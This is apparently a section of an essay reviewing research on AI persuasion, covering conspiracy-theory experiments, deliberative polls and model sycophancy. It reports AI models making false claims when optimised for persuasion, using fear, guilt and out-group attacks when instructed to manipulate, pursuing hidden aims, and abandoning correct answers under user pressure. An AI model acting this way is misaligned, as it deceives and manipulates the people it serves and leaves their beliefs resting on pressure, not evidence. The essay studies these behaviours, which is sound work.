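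Chen and colleagues got a different result when they told models to use facts and evidence, an instruction they borrowed from Hackenburg and colleagues. In 2025, they ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven recent models, on raising the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, the instruction worked no better than asking the model to persuade. It seemed to make Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it clearly made the GPT models less so. GPT-5 increased support for its side by 20 percentage points without the instruction and by only 11 with it.

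When Chen and colleagues compared individual conversations, they found no link between how far people's views shifted and the chatbot's use of sources and numbers. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, were most strongly linked to larger shifts. Calls to action might persuade people, but a chatbot may also be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already started to agree. People's views shifted less when the chatbot challenged what they said, perhaps because chatbots do this more when the person keeps disagreeing.

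These results are compatible if a few relevant facts matter a lot and additional facts matter less. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots that used some facts with chatbots that used more, whereas the conspiracy experiment compared plenty of facts with almost none. In that experiment, the brief chatbot made about a third fewer claims than the standard one and was at least as effective. It may be enough to give people the facts that address their reasons for a belief. Someone who believes the Moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave has much less reason to believe it after learning that a rod held the flag out, and twenty more facts about the Apollo programme may add little.

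The studies also differ on how much conversation adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found chatbots about as effective as written text and no more effective than people paid to persuade. Length and tailoring varied between these studies, so the format alone may not explain the differences. How long the effects lasted also varied. A month after talking to GPT-4o about politics, people retained only about 40% of the original change, whereas the conspiracy believers in the 2024 study kept nearly all of theirs.

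### Can chatbots do the same for false claims?

The specific claims a chatbot uses to persuade people may be false. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned a chatbot that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false. In most versions, the instructions allowed the chatbot to lie. Afterwards, the researchers corrected its inaccurate claims.

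| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | Share of its claims that were false when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
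| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o moved people about as far toward a theory as away from it, so on average they showed little discernment. They thought the chatbot promoting the theory had stronger arguments and gave them more new information, and they did not find it more biased than the one arguing against it. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so they may have preferred the chatbot that took their side. Even if that explains their ratings, it would not help people judge from their own reactions which chatbot was right.

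Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but barely changed how well it argued against them. It got worse at promoting them partly because it failed to argue for the theory at all in 15% of conversations. It often began by stating accurate facts and ended by arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14 points on average. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only about two-thirds as effective as the standard version.

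A chatbot told to be accurate could still mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Most of what the GPT-4o chatbots said in favour of the theories was accurate even without that instruction. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by 11 or 12 points without the instruction and by 5 with it. This is another case of filtered evidence, which checking the claims one by one would not reveal.

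When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2, unlike the other models, argued against it in most conversations and refused in others, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build models that resist such instructions, although users cannot safely assume that a given chatbot will.

People seemed partly able to tell good arguments from bad ones. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. The share who would post in favour of a theory on social media dropped by 24 percentage points after the chatbots argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points with every model after they argued for it. Participants may have wanted to avoid looking foolish, which would not by itself make their private beliefs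 more accurate.

The corrections worked too. After GPT-4o without safeguards had strengthened people's belief, a second, corrective conversation lowered it by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The researchers find this encouraging, and learning that a source has misled you is a good reason to distrust its conclusion. But people who agree with whoever spoke last would also have changed their minds again. A study could distinguish between these explanations by following the honest chatbot with a misleading one that claimed to be correcting it.

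We can't tell good persuasion from bad by its effects on other beliefs either. In the 2024 study, as Dollman (2025) points out in *Debunkbot Analysis*, people became less likely to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed, perhaps because they had learned something general about evidence. But when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had chatbots promote one theory, belief in others rose.

### Why do more persuasive chatbots make more false claims?

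In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by the models and rated 81% of them accurate, using an automated system that largely agreed with professional fact-checkers. But changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 78% of the time with other strategies, but only 62% of the time when it had to concentrate on facts and evidence. With the same shift, GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

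Training could have the same effect. The researchers built a system that predicted how much each possible reply would persuade the listener, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring one. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for false claims, but the system chose replies by their predicted persuasiveness, and accuracy played no part in the selection.

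Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination they could assemble would move opinion by about 16 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, the models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The comparison between the newer models fits this, since Claude raised belief in conspiracy theories at least as much as Gemini did with less than half the share of false claims. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of accurate ones and make up plausible ones.

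Greater persuasiveness does not always come with lower accuracy. Training open models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made them more accurate but hardly more persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also showed that GPT-4o could argue against conspiracy theories about as well when instructed to be accurate as when not. A system can be both accurate and persuasive when the facts support its side, but rewarding only persuasion does not itself encourage accuracy.

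### What can a listener infer from being moved?

Suppose Amir talks to a chatbot that was told to argue either for the truth or against it, and he thinks the two equally likely. If he is like the participants who talked to GPT-4o without safeguards, moving by at least 40 points has a likelihood ratio of 16 to 7, or about 2.3, in favour of the chatbot being right. That should raise his probability that it is right from 50% to 70%. If he moves less, or not at all, the ratio is 84 to 93, or 0.9, and his probability should fall to about 47%. He would therefore learn almost nothing about who is right from most changes of mind after such a conversation. These figures are rough and come from people who were already unsure about conspiracy theories, so they may not carry over to other subjects.

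Amir would also learn little from the number of facts. When an advocate searched 20 laboratories for an incident to show him, finding one had a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. A chatbot has far more facts to choose from. Suppose it has a 99% chance of finding 25 true facts that suggest the risk from AI is high if the risk really is high, and a 95% chance if the risk is low. Seeing those facts should barely raise Amir's credence from 10%. If he instead treated each fact as separate evidence with a ratio of 1.14, he would multiply his odds by about 26 and end up at 75%.

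This calculation is about how many facts are in the pile, so a single fact could still justify a large change if the chatbot would have been very unlikely to find it for a false conclusion. Amir should also give more weight to a fact that removes one of his own reasons, as the rod does for the person who noticed the flag. He had those reasons before the conversation started, so the chatbot could not have chosen them.

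Checking a chatbot's claims can help, but finding a false claim is much stronger evidence about its conclusion than finding a true one. With standard GPT-4o, 22.8% of claims were false when it argued for a conspiracy theory and 4.5% when it argued against one. If Amir picked a claim at random and found it false, he should multiply the odds that the chatbot was on the wrong side by about 5. If the claim was true, he should multiply them by only 0.8. When GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, the figures were 5.9% and 4.0%, so a false claim would multiply the odds by only about 1.5. Mistakes are weaker evidence against a chatbot's conclusion when the chatbot is more careful with individual facts.

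### How far do these results apply to AI risk?

Conspiracy theories suit these experiments because researchers nearly always know which change of mind is an improvement. Nobody knows this about AI risk. If one chatbot raised a person's estimate of the risk from 5% to 40% and another lowered someone else's from 40% to 5%, no fact-checker could say whose estimate had become more accurate.

The reasons behind the beliefs also differ. Many believers in conspiracy theories rely on specific factual mistakes, which a chatbot can correct. Ruth may have some mistaken beliefs about AI too, or may never have heard of the agents that got loose from OpenAI. But a chatbot can't look up how fast the world changes or how far to trust long theoretical arguments, which were the main points of dispute in the 2023 forecasting project. Fluent writing may persuade people more on such questions than it does on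 conspiracy theories, though no experiment has tested this.

Party politics and AI risk both involve values and loyalties, and fact-checking can't settle who is right overall in either. But choosing a candidate depends partly on what one wants, whereas a credence in existential catastrophe is only about what will happen. Voters also know much more about Trump than most people know about AI safety. We might therefore expect a chatbot to move people further on AI risk than the two to four points people moved in the American election study.

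People would also respond differently because the speaker was an AI. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions. Someone who fears AI probably trusts it less, so a reassuring chatbot might have the least effect on the people who are most worried. A chatbot's warning about AI is only as informative as its instructions and training allow, even though it might seem to be testimony against its own interest.

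A few experiments have used topics closer to AI risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes one with 8,913 people, ten models and nine topics, including self-driving cars, AI in schools and AI in court decisions. The models posed as helpful assistants while steering people towards a position chosen in advance. Someone could change their mind about all three of these topics without changing how likely they think an existential catastrophe is.

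In an experiment described in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), people talked with AI agents instructed not to manipulate or deceive them. Examples of forbidden behaviour included inventing a celebrity's opinion and aggressively telling people they would regret their choices. An agent that broke the rule by presenting only convenient facts would be much harder to catch.

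No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some people to a chatbot arguing that existential risk is high and others to one arguing that it is low. An experiment would need both groups because persuasion may be easier in one direction. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots moved people further towards liberal positions than towards conservative ones, but could not tell whether the models, the issues or the participants caused the difference.

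Mikhail Samin created a chatbot to convince people that AI might kill everyone. In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025), he says that it makes valid and rigorous arguments. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, and to "pill" people is to convert them.) Users could rate how far it had changed their minds, with the top of the scale labelled "completely changed my mind". The 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. They are weak evidence of its effect, since people chose whether to answer and at least one gave a zero because they already agreed.

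One reader found that the chatbot had cited a 69% figure that was not in the paper it named, and a quotation that did not exist. Samin replied that such fabrications were rare, that the page warned about false links, and that the chatbot had told the same reader that most machine learning researchers do not expect AI to kill everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a model can fabricate things like these without any intention to deceive, because fabrications become more common when it has to supply a lot of information.

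Another reader asked whether the method would work just as well for false beliefs, such as fears about vaccines. Samin said it depended on being right, but he also said he was keeping the instructions private in case someone adapted them to argue for anything. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o raised belief in false theories about as effectively as it lowered it, which supports his worry more than his answer.

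Instructing a chatbot to be accurate might help less in debates about AI risk than it did with conspiracy theories. It worked there partly because GPT-4o struggled to produce accurate arguments for false claims and often argued against them instead. On AI risk, a chatbot could probably argue at length for either side without stating a falsehood.

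## How can influence be judged when nobody knows the right answer?

Accuracy was the test in the conspiracy experiments, but it can't be the test for long-run AI risk, because even the outcome would be weak evidence of whose credence was right. A catastrophe would favour a forecast of 40% over one of 5% by only 8 to 1, and there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts. The absence of one would favour the 5% forecast by only about 1.6 to 1.

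People also need to find out who was right to learn whom to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right or always wrong. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people came to follow the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate one 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. Someone who listens to the same speaker on AI risk for years may likewise learn little about how far to trust them.

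Other tests don't require knowing the right answer. An observer can compare a change of mind with the result of a trusted process, examine the means the speaker used, or find out whether the same speaker could have persuaded people of the opposite view.

### Comparison with a deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the survey again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to study the question.

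In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used such polls as a standard for judging AI influence. They took 65 policy proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six of the topics came from a 2023 forum on AI chatbots. They then asked 4,088 Americans for their views on one topic before and after a conversation with one of six leading AI models. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead of the policy topic. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

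Average opinion on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the polls, both on the questions about chatbots and on those about taxes, benefits, climate and voting. The researchers found no such pattern among the people who had talked about travel, which suggests that discussing the topic made the difference. But that group was only a third as large, so the researchers could have missed a weak pattern.

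The six models had similar effects on people's views, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable it was. How much people like a chatbot may therefore reveal little about how much it influences them.

Unlike the original polls, the AI conversations did not reduce polarisation. In the polls, people's answers moved closer together, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, answers were slightly more spread out and the party gap had hardly changed. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group, so the conversations may not have increased polarisation. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the merits, might explain the difference between the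 polls and the conversations, but they did not test this.

### Does the same direction mean the same process?

Averages can match even when people have changed their minds in different ways. Imagine that half of a group starts at 30 on a 100-point scale and the other half at 70. Deliberation moves them to 45 and 65. A chatbot leaves the first half at 30 and moves the second to 80. Both raise the average by 5 points, but deliberation halves the gap between the two camps, while the chatbot widens it. The actual results were less extreme, since the shifts still correlated with those in the polls within groups of people who shared a party or an initial view.

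Even if every individual moved by the same amount in both settings, the causes could differ. A flattering chatbot and a weekend of careful study might both increase someone's support for solar power. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and say developers should not use their benchmark as a training target. They also point out that a chatbot could have a better influence than a poll, for example by providing a relevant fact missing from the poll's briefing. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of manipulation.

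Deliberative polls are attractive mainly because people can agree on a fair procedure without agreeing on the answer. But on AI risk, they might not agree on the procedure. Someone has to decide which experts count as mainstream and whether extinction gets half of the briefing or one paragraph. These decisions could affect the result. People can also become less polarised without reasoning better. If Ruth and her brother settled on 20% to keep the peace at home, their views would be closer, but they would have learned nothing about AI.

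The existing polls also covered a different kind of question. Participants in the 2023 forum considered, for example, whether chatbots should be as human-like as possible and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with them, and their answers depend partly on what they value. None of the 65 proposals was about how probable an existential catastrophe is. Opinions about AI from 2023 may also be out of date already.

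A new poll on AI risk could still help. If 500 citizens studied materials that both camps had approved and their median credence rose from 5% to 8%, Ruth would have reason to ask what her friend had told her that the citizens hadn't heard. If it rose to 20% instead, her brother would have reason to ask the same about the engineer.

### Inspecting the means of persuasion

Another approach is to look at how a speaker persuades people instead of what they end up believing. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind say that rational persuasion has transparent goals, offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and lets the listener reflect. It succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary for the public,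 describes rational persuasion as helping people make choices in their own interest. That description fits King's example of a healthcare decision, but it is hard to apply to Ruth because nobody knows which credence would serve her interests best.

The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They instructed Gemini 3 Pro to persuade people to take an assigned side on public policy, investments or health supplements. One group talked to a version told to use manipulative techniques. Another talked to a version told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

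Another language model searched the public policy conversations for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them.

| Public policy studies | AI responses with at least one technique | Initial opponents who switched sides |
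|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions to manipulate | 30.3% | 49% |
| AI with the same goal but no such instructions | 8.8% | 46% |
| One-sided cards | Not applicable | 31% |

The AI used manipulative techniques more than three times as often when told to, but the difference between 49% and 46% could easily be chance. The instructions seemed to matter more on health, where 55% of initial opponents switched sides when the AI had the instructions and 41% did when it didn't. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so they can't say which ones might have caused the difference on health.

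In those policy conversations, people tended to move less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on institutions. The AI may have resorted to fear when people were already resisting, so this doesn't show that fear backfires. Likewise, if Ruth's friend tried to make her feel guilty, we can't conclude that guilt changed her mind.

Identifying the techniques is also difficult. The language model matched the experts' labels on about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases. In a small further check, experts and lay raters agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

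AI risk makes some of these judgements even harder. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. An observer would need to know how great the danger is to tell whether a warning of extinction exaggerates it. Similarly, a promise that AI will soon cure most diseases counts as false only if that is very unlikely. Other techniques are easier to recognise without settling the dispute. If Ruth's friend said that only a heartless person could stay calm about AI, or the engineer said that only cranks worry about it, each would be applying social pressure whatever the actual risk.

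None of the eight techniques covers leaving out inconvenient facts, so a speaker could pass this check while presenting heavily filtered evidence. Both versions of the AI argued for one side, as the cards did.

Hidden aims are easier to study because researchers can reveal them to only some listeners. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling it as an AI made almost no difference. People who knew its intention also found it less warm and more manipulative. A similar notice in Costello and colleagues' smaller experiment on conspiracy beliefs had no clear effect.

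If Ruth would have changed her mind less if she had known that her friend planned the conversation, then some of the change depended on her not knowing. But a smaller change isn't necessarily better reasoned, because a warning could make people discount good arguments as much as bad ones.

### Predicting and tracing belief change

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether manipulative language helps predict how far people's beliefs move. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the AI had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or benign. The researchers scored the conversations on nine measures of manipulation, honesty or persuasiveness from earlier work. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was clearly related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just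 0.14.

Language models did better when asked to predict each person's final belief from the conversation and the person's initial belief. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, but its predictions were off by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. Information about people's backgrounds and personalities didn't consistently help.

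Even a perfect prediction of Ruth's move to 40% would not show why she moved. The prediction might be based on the strength of the arguments, or on Ruth's anxiety and her friend's charm. Judging how well she reasoned would also require predicting what she would have believed after hearing weaker arguments, which Shen and colleagues did not test.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people talked to GPT-5 about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" and rated their agreement after each of its messages. The researchers sorted 84 of these records into two patterns. About half of the people hardly changed their ratings, ending an average of 4 points closer to the AI's side. The rest ended 44 points closer, typically after jumping a long way early on and then drifting partly back.

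Records like these can show which message came just before a jump. If Ruth's credence had jumped when her friend described a survey, that would look more like a response to evidence than a jump when he began to cry. The drift back could also be a warning sign, because if people who jump can expect to come part of the way back, conservation of expected evidence implies that they jumped too far. But noisy ratings produce the same pattern, since an answer that happens to be too high is usually followed by a lower one. With enough records, researchers could apply Augenblick and Rabin's test for excess movement.

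Moore and colleagues also scored the AI's messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. Among 32 people, appeals to authority were associated with smaller changes, while logic and emotion were not clearly related to the size of the change. That sample is too small to show that emotion has no effect. Asking for a rating after every message may also have affected how people responded.

### The symmetry test

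A speaker's influence is easier to interpret if the speaker also argues the opposite case to similar listeners. Suppose a speaker tells 100 people that the risk from AI is high and another 100 that it is low. Everyone starts with a credence of around 50%. The first group's average rises by 12 points, and the second's falls by 11.

In a simple model, part of each change comes from influence that the speaker can use for either side (s), and part comes from an advantage that one side has over the other (a):

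rise after the alarming talk = s + a

fall after the reassuring talk = s − a

If the changes are +12 and −11, s is 11.5 and a is 0.5. Nearly all of the rise came from influence that would have worked as well in the other direction, so the rise is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. If the changes are +12 and −3, s is 7.5 and a is 4.5, so more than a third of the rise depended on which side the speaker took.

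Chance can also create a small gap. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between the sizes of the two groups' changes has a margin of error of about 4 points. A rise of 12 points in one group is therefore consistent with perfect symmetry if the other group falls by 11, but not if it falls by only 3.

How much evidence a change in belief requires also depends on the starting point. For people who start at 20%, a rise of 12 points multiplies their odds by 1.9, while a fall of 11 points divides them by 2.5. The fall therefore requires stronger evidence, even though the two changes are almost equal in percentage points.

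Ruth and her brother accidentally went through something like this test, since their odds moved equally far in opposite directions after their two evenings. The speakers were different, and two people are far too few for an experiment, but each has some reason to wonder whether the other's companion would have been just as convincing.

Questions with known answers show how well the test works. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chatbot persuaded people to accept a false answer 82% of the time and a true one 76% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The test would have correctly shown that being persuaded was not a sign of having heard the truth. Across their experiments, true answers were more persuasive than false ones only among people who had been very confident in their original answers.

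An uneven result is harder to interpret because the side that moves people further can be the wrong one. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 moved people further towards the mostly false theories than away from them.

### What the symmetry test misses

Equal movement towards opposite conclusions doesn't prove that people reasoned badly, because both cases may be strong. A juror who has heard only the prosecution may reasonably lean towards guilt, and one who has heard only the defence towards acquittal. Both would be responding to good reasons, but neither should reach a verdict before hearing the other side.

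How much listeners should change their views also depends on whether they know that the speaker would have argued for either side. If they do, and the case is about as good as they expected, they should hardly change their views, since the speaker would have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion. Changes of +12 and −11 would then show that they had failed to allow for how the speaker chose the arguments. If they thought the speaker was sincere, changing their views was more reasonable.

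An audience can move further toward one side because of the speaker rather than the arguments. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four language models debate 145 questions without agreed answers, many of them moral dilemmas. The models were more persuasive when defending the side they had favoured beforehand, even though another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant. The judges were also language models, so people might respond differently. But a researcher worried about AI risk may well give a reassuring talk with less conviction than an alarming one. An experiment could reduce this problem by using speakers from both camps and having each argue both sides.

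The audience can also be biased towards one side. Moore and colleagues ran a matched test on language models playing human listeners. One listener rose from 1% to 93% agreement that felons should regain the right to vote, but in another run, a listener that started at 99% did not move when GPT-5 argued against the claim. The simulated listeners also moved further, on average, when the speaker just repeated a claim than when GPT-5 argued for it. A simulation that kept track of related beliefs did better on both counts, but researchers would still need real people to test whether an argument about AI risk moves people equally in both directions. Real audiences may also be biased, since alarm is easier to dramatise and reassurance is more pleasant to believe.

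Finally, the test measures how groups respond. Ruth can't hear the alarming case, forget it, and then hear the reassuring one. She can learn how people like her usually respond, but not exactly how she would have responded.

The table applies equally to reversals towards alarm and towards reassurance.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a deliberative poll | A change much larger than balanced study and discussion produce, or in the opposite direction | Biased briefing materials, conformity within the group, or good reasons that the poll's participants never heard |
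| Inspection of the means | Hidden aims, guilt, ridicule and invented facts | Selective use of true facts, whether a technique actually changed the person's mind, and whether fears or promises are exaggerated |
| Tracing belief after each message | Which message came before a jump, and whether credences move more than they should | Why that message worked, and how repeated questions affected the answers |
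| Symmetry | Influence that the speaker could have used just as well for the opposite view | Two strong cases, a speaker who argues better for one side, a biased audience, and how a particular person would have responded |

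## Can an AI system tell a good reason from pressure?

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot about her dinner, and it agrees that 40% sounds right. Its agreement is evidence only if worse reasons would have made it less likely to agree. A chatbot that always agrees or always objects gives her a likelihood ratio of 1. AI systems therefore need discernment as listeners, just as people do.

### What it means for a model to change its mind

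A language model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that developers set during training. A conversation normally doesn't change the weights and only adds to the context, the text that the model processes before each reply. If a chatbot concedes a point to one user, the concession usually won't carry over to its conversations with others.

Within one conversation, a change of belief could mean a different answer, a different stated probability or a different internal state, and one can change without the others. A model could raise its stated probability of catastrophe from 10% to 30% and still answer "probably not", or concede a point politely and then act as before. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured both what models said and what they did, such as whether a model that endorsed veganism would choose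 a vegan restaurant. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases and its behaviour in 41%. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 25% and 40%, so changes in its stated position would not have reliably shown whether its behaviour had changed.

Researchers can study a model's internal states by changing parts of its network and observing the effects. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. The models then deferred less to users' mistakes, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Giving in to pressure and learning from correction seem to depend partly on the same weights.

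### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and training then makes highly rated replies more likely. Shapira and colleagues explain that both people and these second models tend to rate replies higher when they affirm the user. Training can therefore reward agreement that nobody asked for, even when the user is wrong.

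Shapira and colleagues doubt that approval-seeking fully explains sycophancy. They asked four leading models factual questions, each accompanied by a claim that a wrong answer was right, and varied the claim's supposed source. The models adopted wrong answers from experts and textbooks more often than from users. They followed the user about as often when told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the reply. On this account, models are sycophantic mostly because they give a user's bare assertion too much weight as evidence. But a model that learned to agree during training might keep doing so whoever was reading, so the result doesn't rule out the ratings as a cause.

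### Experiments that separate pressure from evidence

Many tests of sycophancy only measure how often a model gives up a right answer, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran two tests on four small open models. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it had answered incorrectly, it received a note with relevant evidence, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion.

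| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 changed its answer about three times as often when given evidence as when pressured, while the two Llama models changed theirs more often when pressured. The comparison is rough because the questions a model gets right differ from those it gets wrong.

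More capable models tend to resist pressure better, but not always because they are better at telling it from a good reason. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 98% and 27%, about 1.3 times as high for each model. Opus 5 was much harder to persuade, but when it did adopt an answer, that was no better a sign that the source was trustworthy. It may have been more confident in its own answers.

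Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models in conversations where a user pressed them for four turns. In one, a maths teacher insisted with growing contempt that 5 × 9 is 54. Newer models gave in less. In a second set of scenes, Anthropic's models gave in 7% of the time, OpenAI's 38% and Meta's 58%, though most of that difference came from a single scene. The users never offered a good reason, so the experiment can't show which models would have changed their answers in response to one. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) has the same limitation. In that study, more capable models facing unanimous opposition on moral questions gave way 41.5% of the time and less capable ones 91.5%.

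Details that are irrelevant to the truth also affect a model's answers. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026), a persuasive false argument raised one model's error rate from 1% to 67% when it came before the question, but only to 40% when it came after the answer options. An argument is equally good evidence in either place. Attributing the advice to an authority or phrasing it confidently also increased errors, by 10 to 27 percentage points.

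Ni found that a model's earlier words can also keep it from changing its answer. Showing the model its own correct reasoning protected it from bad advice. But when its earlier reasoning was wrong, a short correct note fixed only 23% of its answers, compared with 80% when the model did not see that reasoning. Ruth might get a different answer about AI risk if she asked for the chatbot's view before telling it her friend's argument.

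### Training models to resist and to accept

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to train both abilities together. Two models discussed trivia questions, producing several possible replies at each turn. The researchers scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to later, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Half of the training examples rewarded holding firm and half rewarded changing an answer.

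Before balanced training, asking Llama 3.1 (70B) whether it was sure cut its accuracy from 73% to 40%. Afterwards, the question made almost no difference, and the model accepted misinformation 23% of the time, down from 61%. Training only for resistance lowered that rate to 15% but also made models reject good corrections. On a test with equal amounts of good and bad persuasion, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 49% to 64%.

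Later attempts have had mixed results. Ma and colleagues trained one model only to withstand pressure. On one set of questions, it gave in 33 points less often but also accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. Training for both goals helped, but the two abilities still didn't improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found a similar trade-off without any training. They told 23 open models that several other models all disagreed with them. When the group was wrong, the models abandoned 23% of their correct answers on a broad test of knowledge and 71% on questions about obscure facts. Instructions meant to help the models resist pressure mostly made them reject right and wrong groups alike. But asking a model to work through the problem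 first improved resistance by 7 points and openness to correction by 10 in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. Where they couldn't, the trade-off remained.

This is a discouraging result for AI risk. A model can check whether Ruth multiplied her probabilities correctly, but it can't derive the chance of catastrophe and compare that with hers. The kind of training Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used also needs correct answers for scoring. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) suggests a way round this. Its prompts include a text with evidence on a question, such as whether a universal basic income would reduce poverty, and a user who asserts the opposite of what the text supports. Sometimes the user claims to be an economist with years of experience. The desired reply follows the text, so researchers can score the model's reply without knowing who is right about basic income.

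### Drifting over long conversations

Models can also change their views when nobody is arguing with them. Geng and colleagues had models read long political works and then answer survey questions. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%, generally in the direction of what they had read. When GPT-5 instead did its own research by reading short extracts and summaries, it changed only 1.7% of its positions.

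Reading a good book might be an excellent reason to change one's mind, so the researchers tested whether the relevant content was responsible by hiding the sentences most closely related to each question. A selection of conservative works had shifted Grok 4 in 90% of cases, and the rate was the same with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. This suggests that the general tone of the text caused much of the shift, although the software may have missed other relevant sentences. For DeepSeek V3.1, hiding the sentences reduced the shift on the same works from 17% to 7%.

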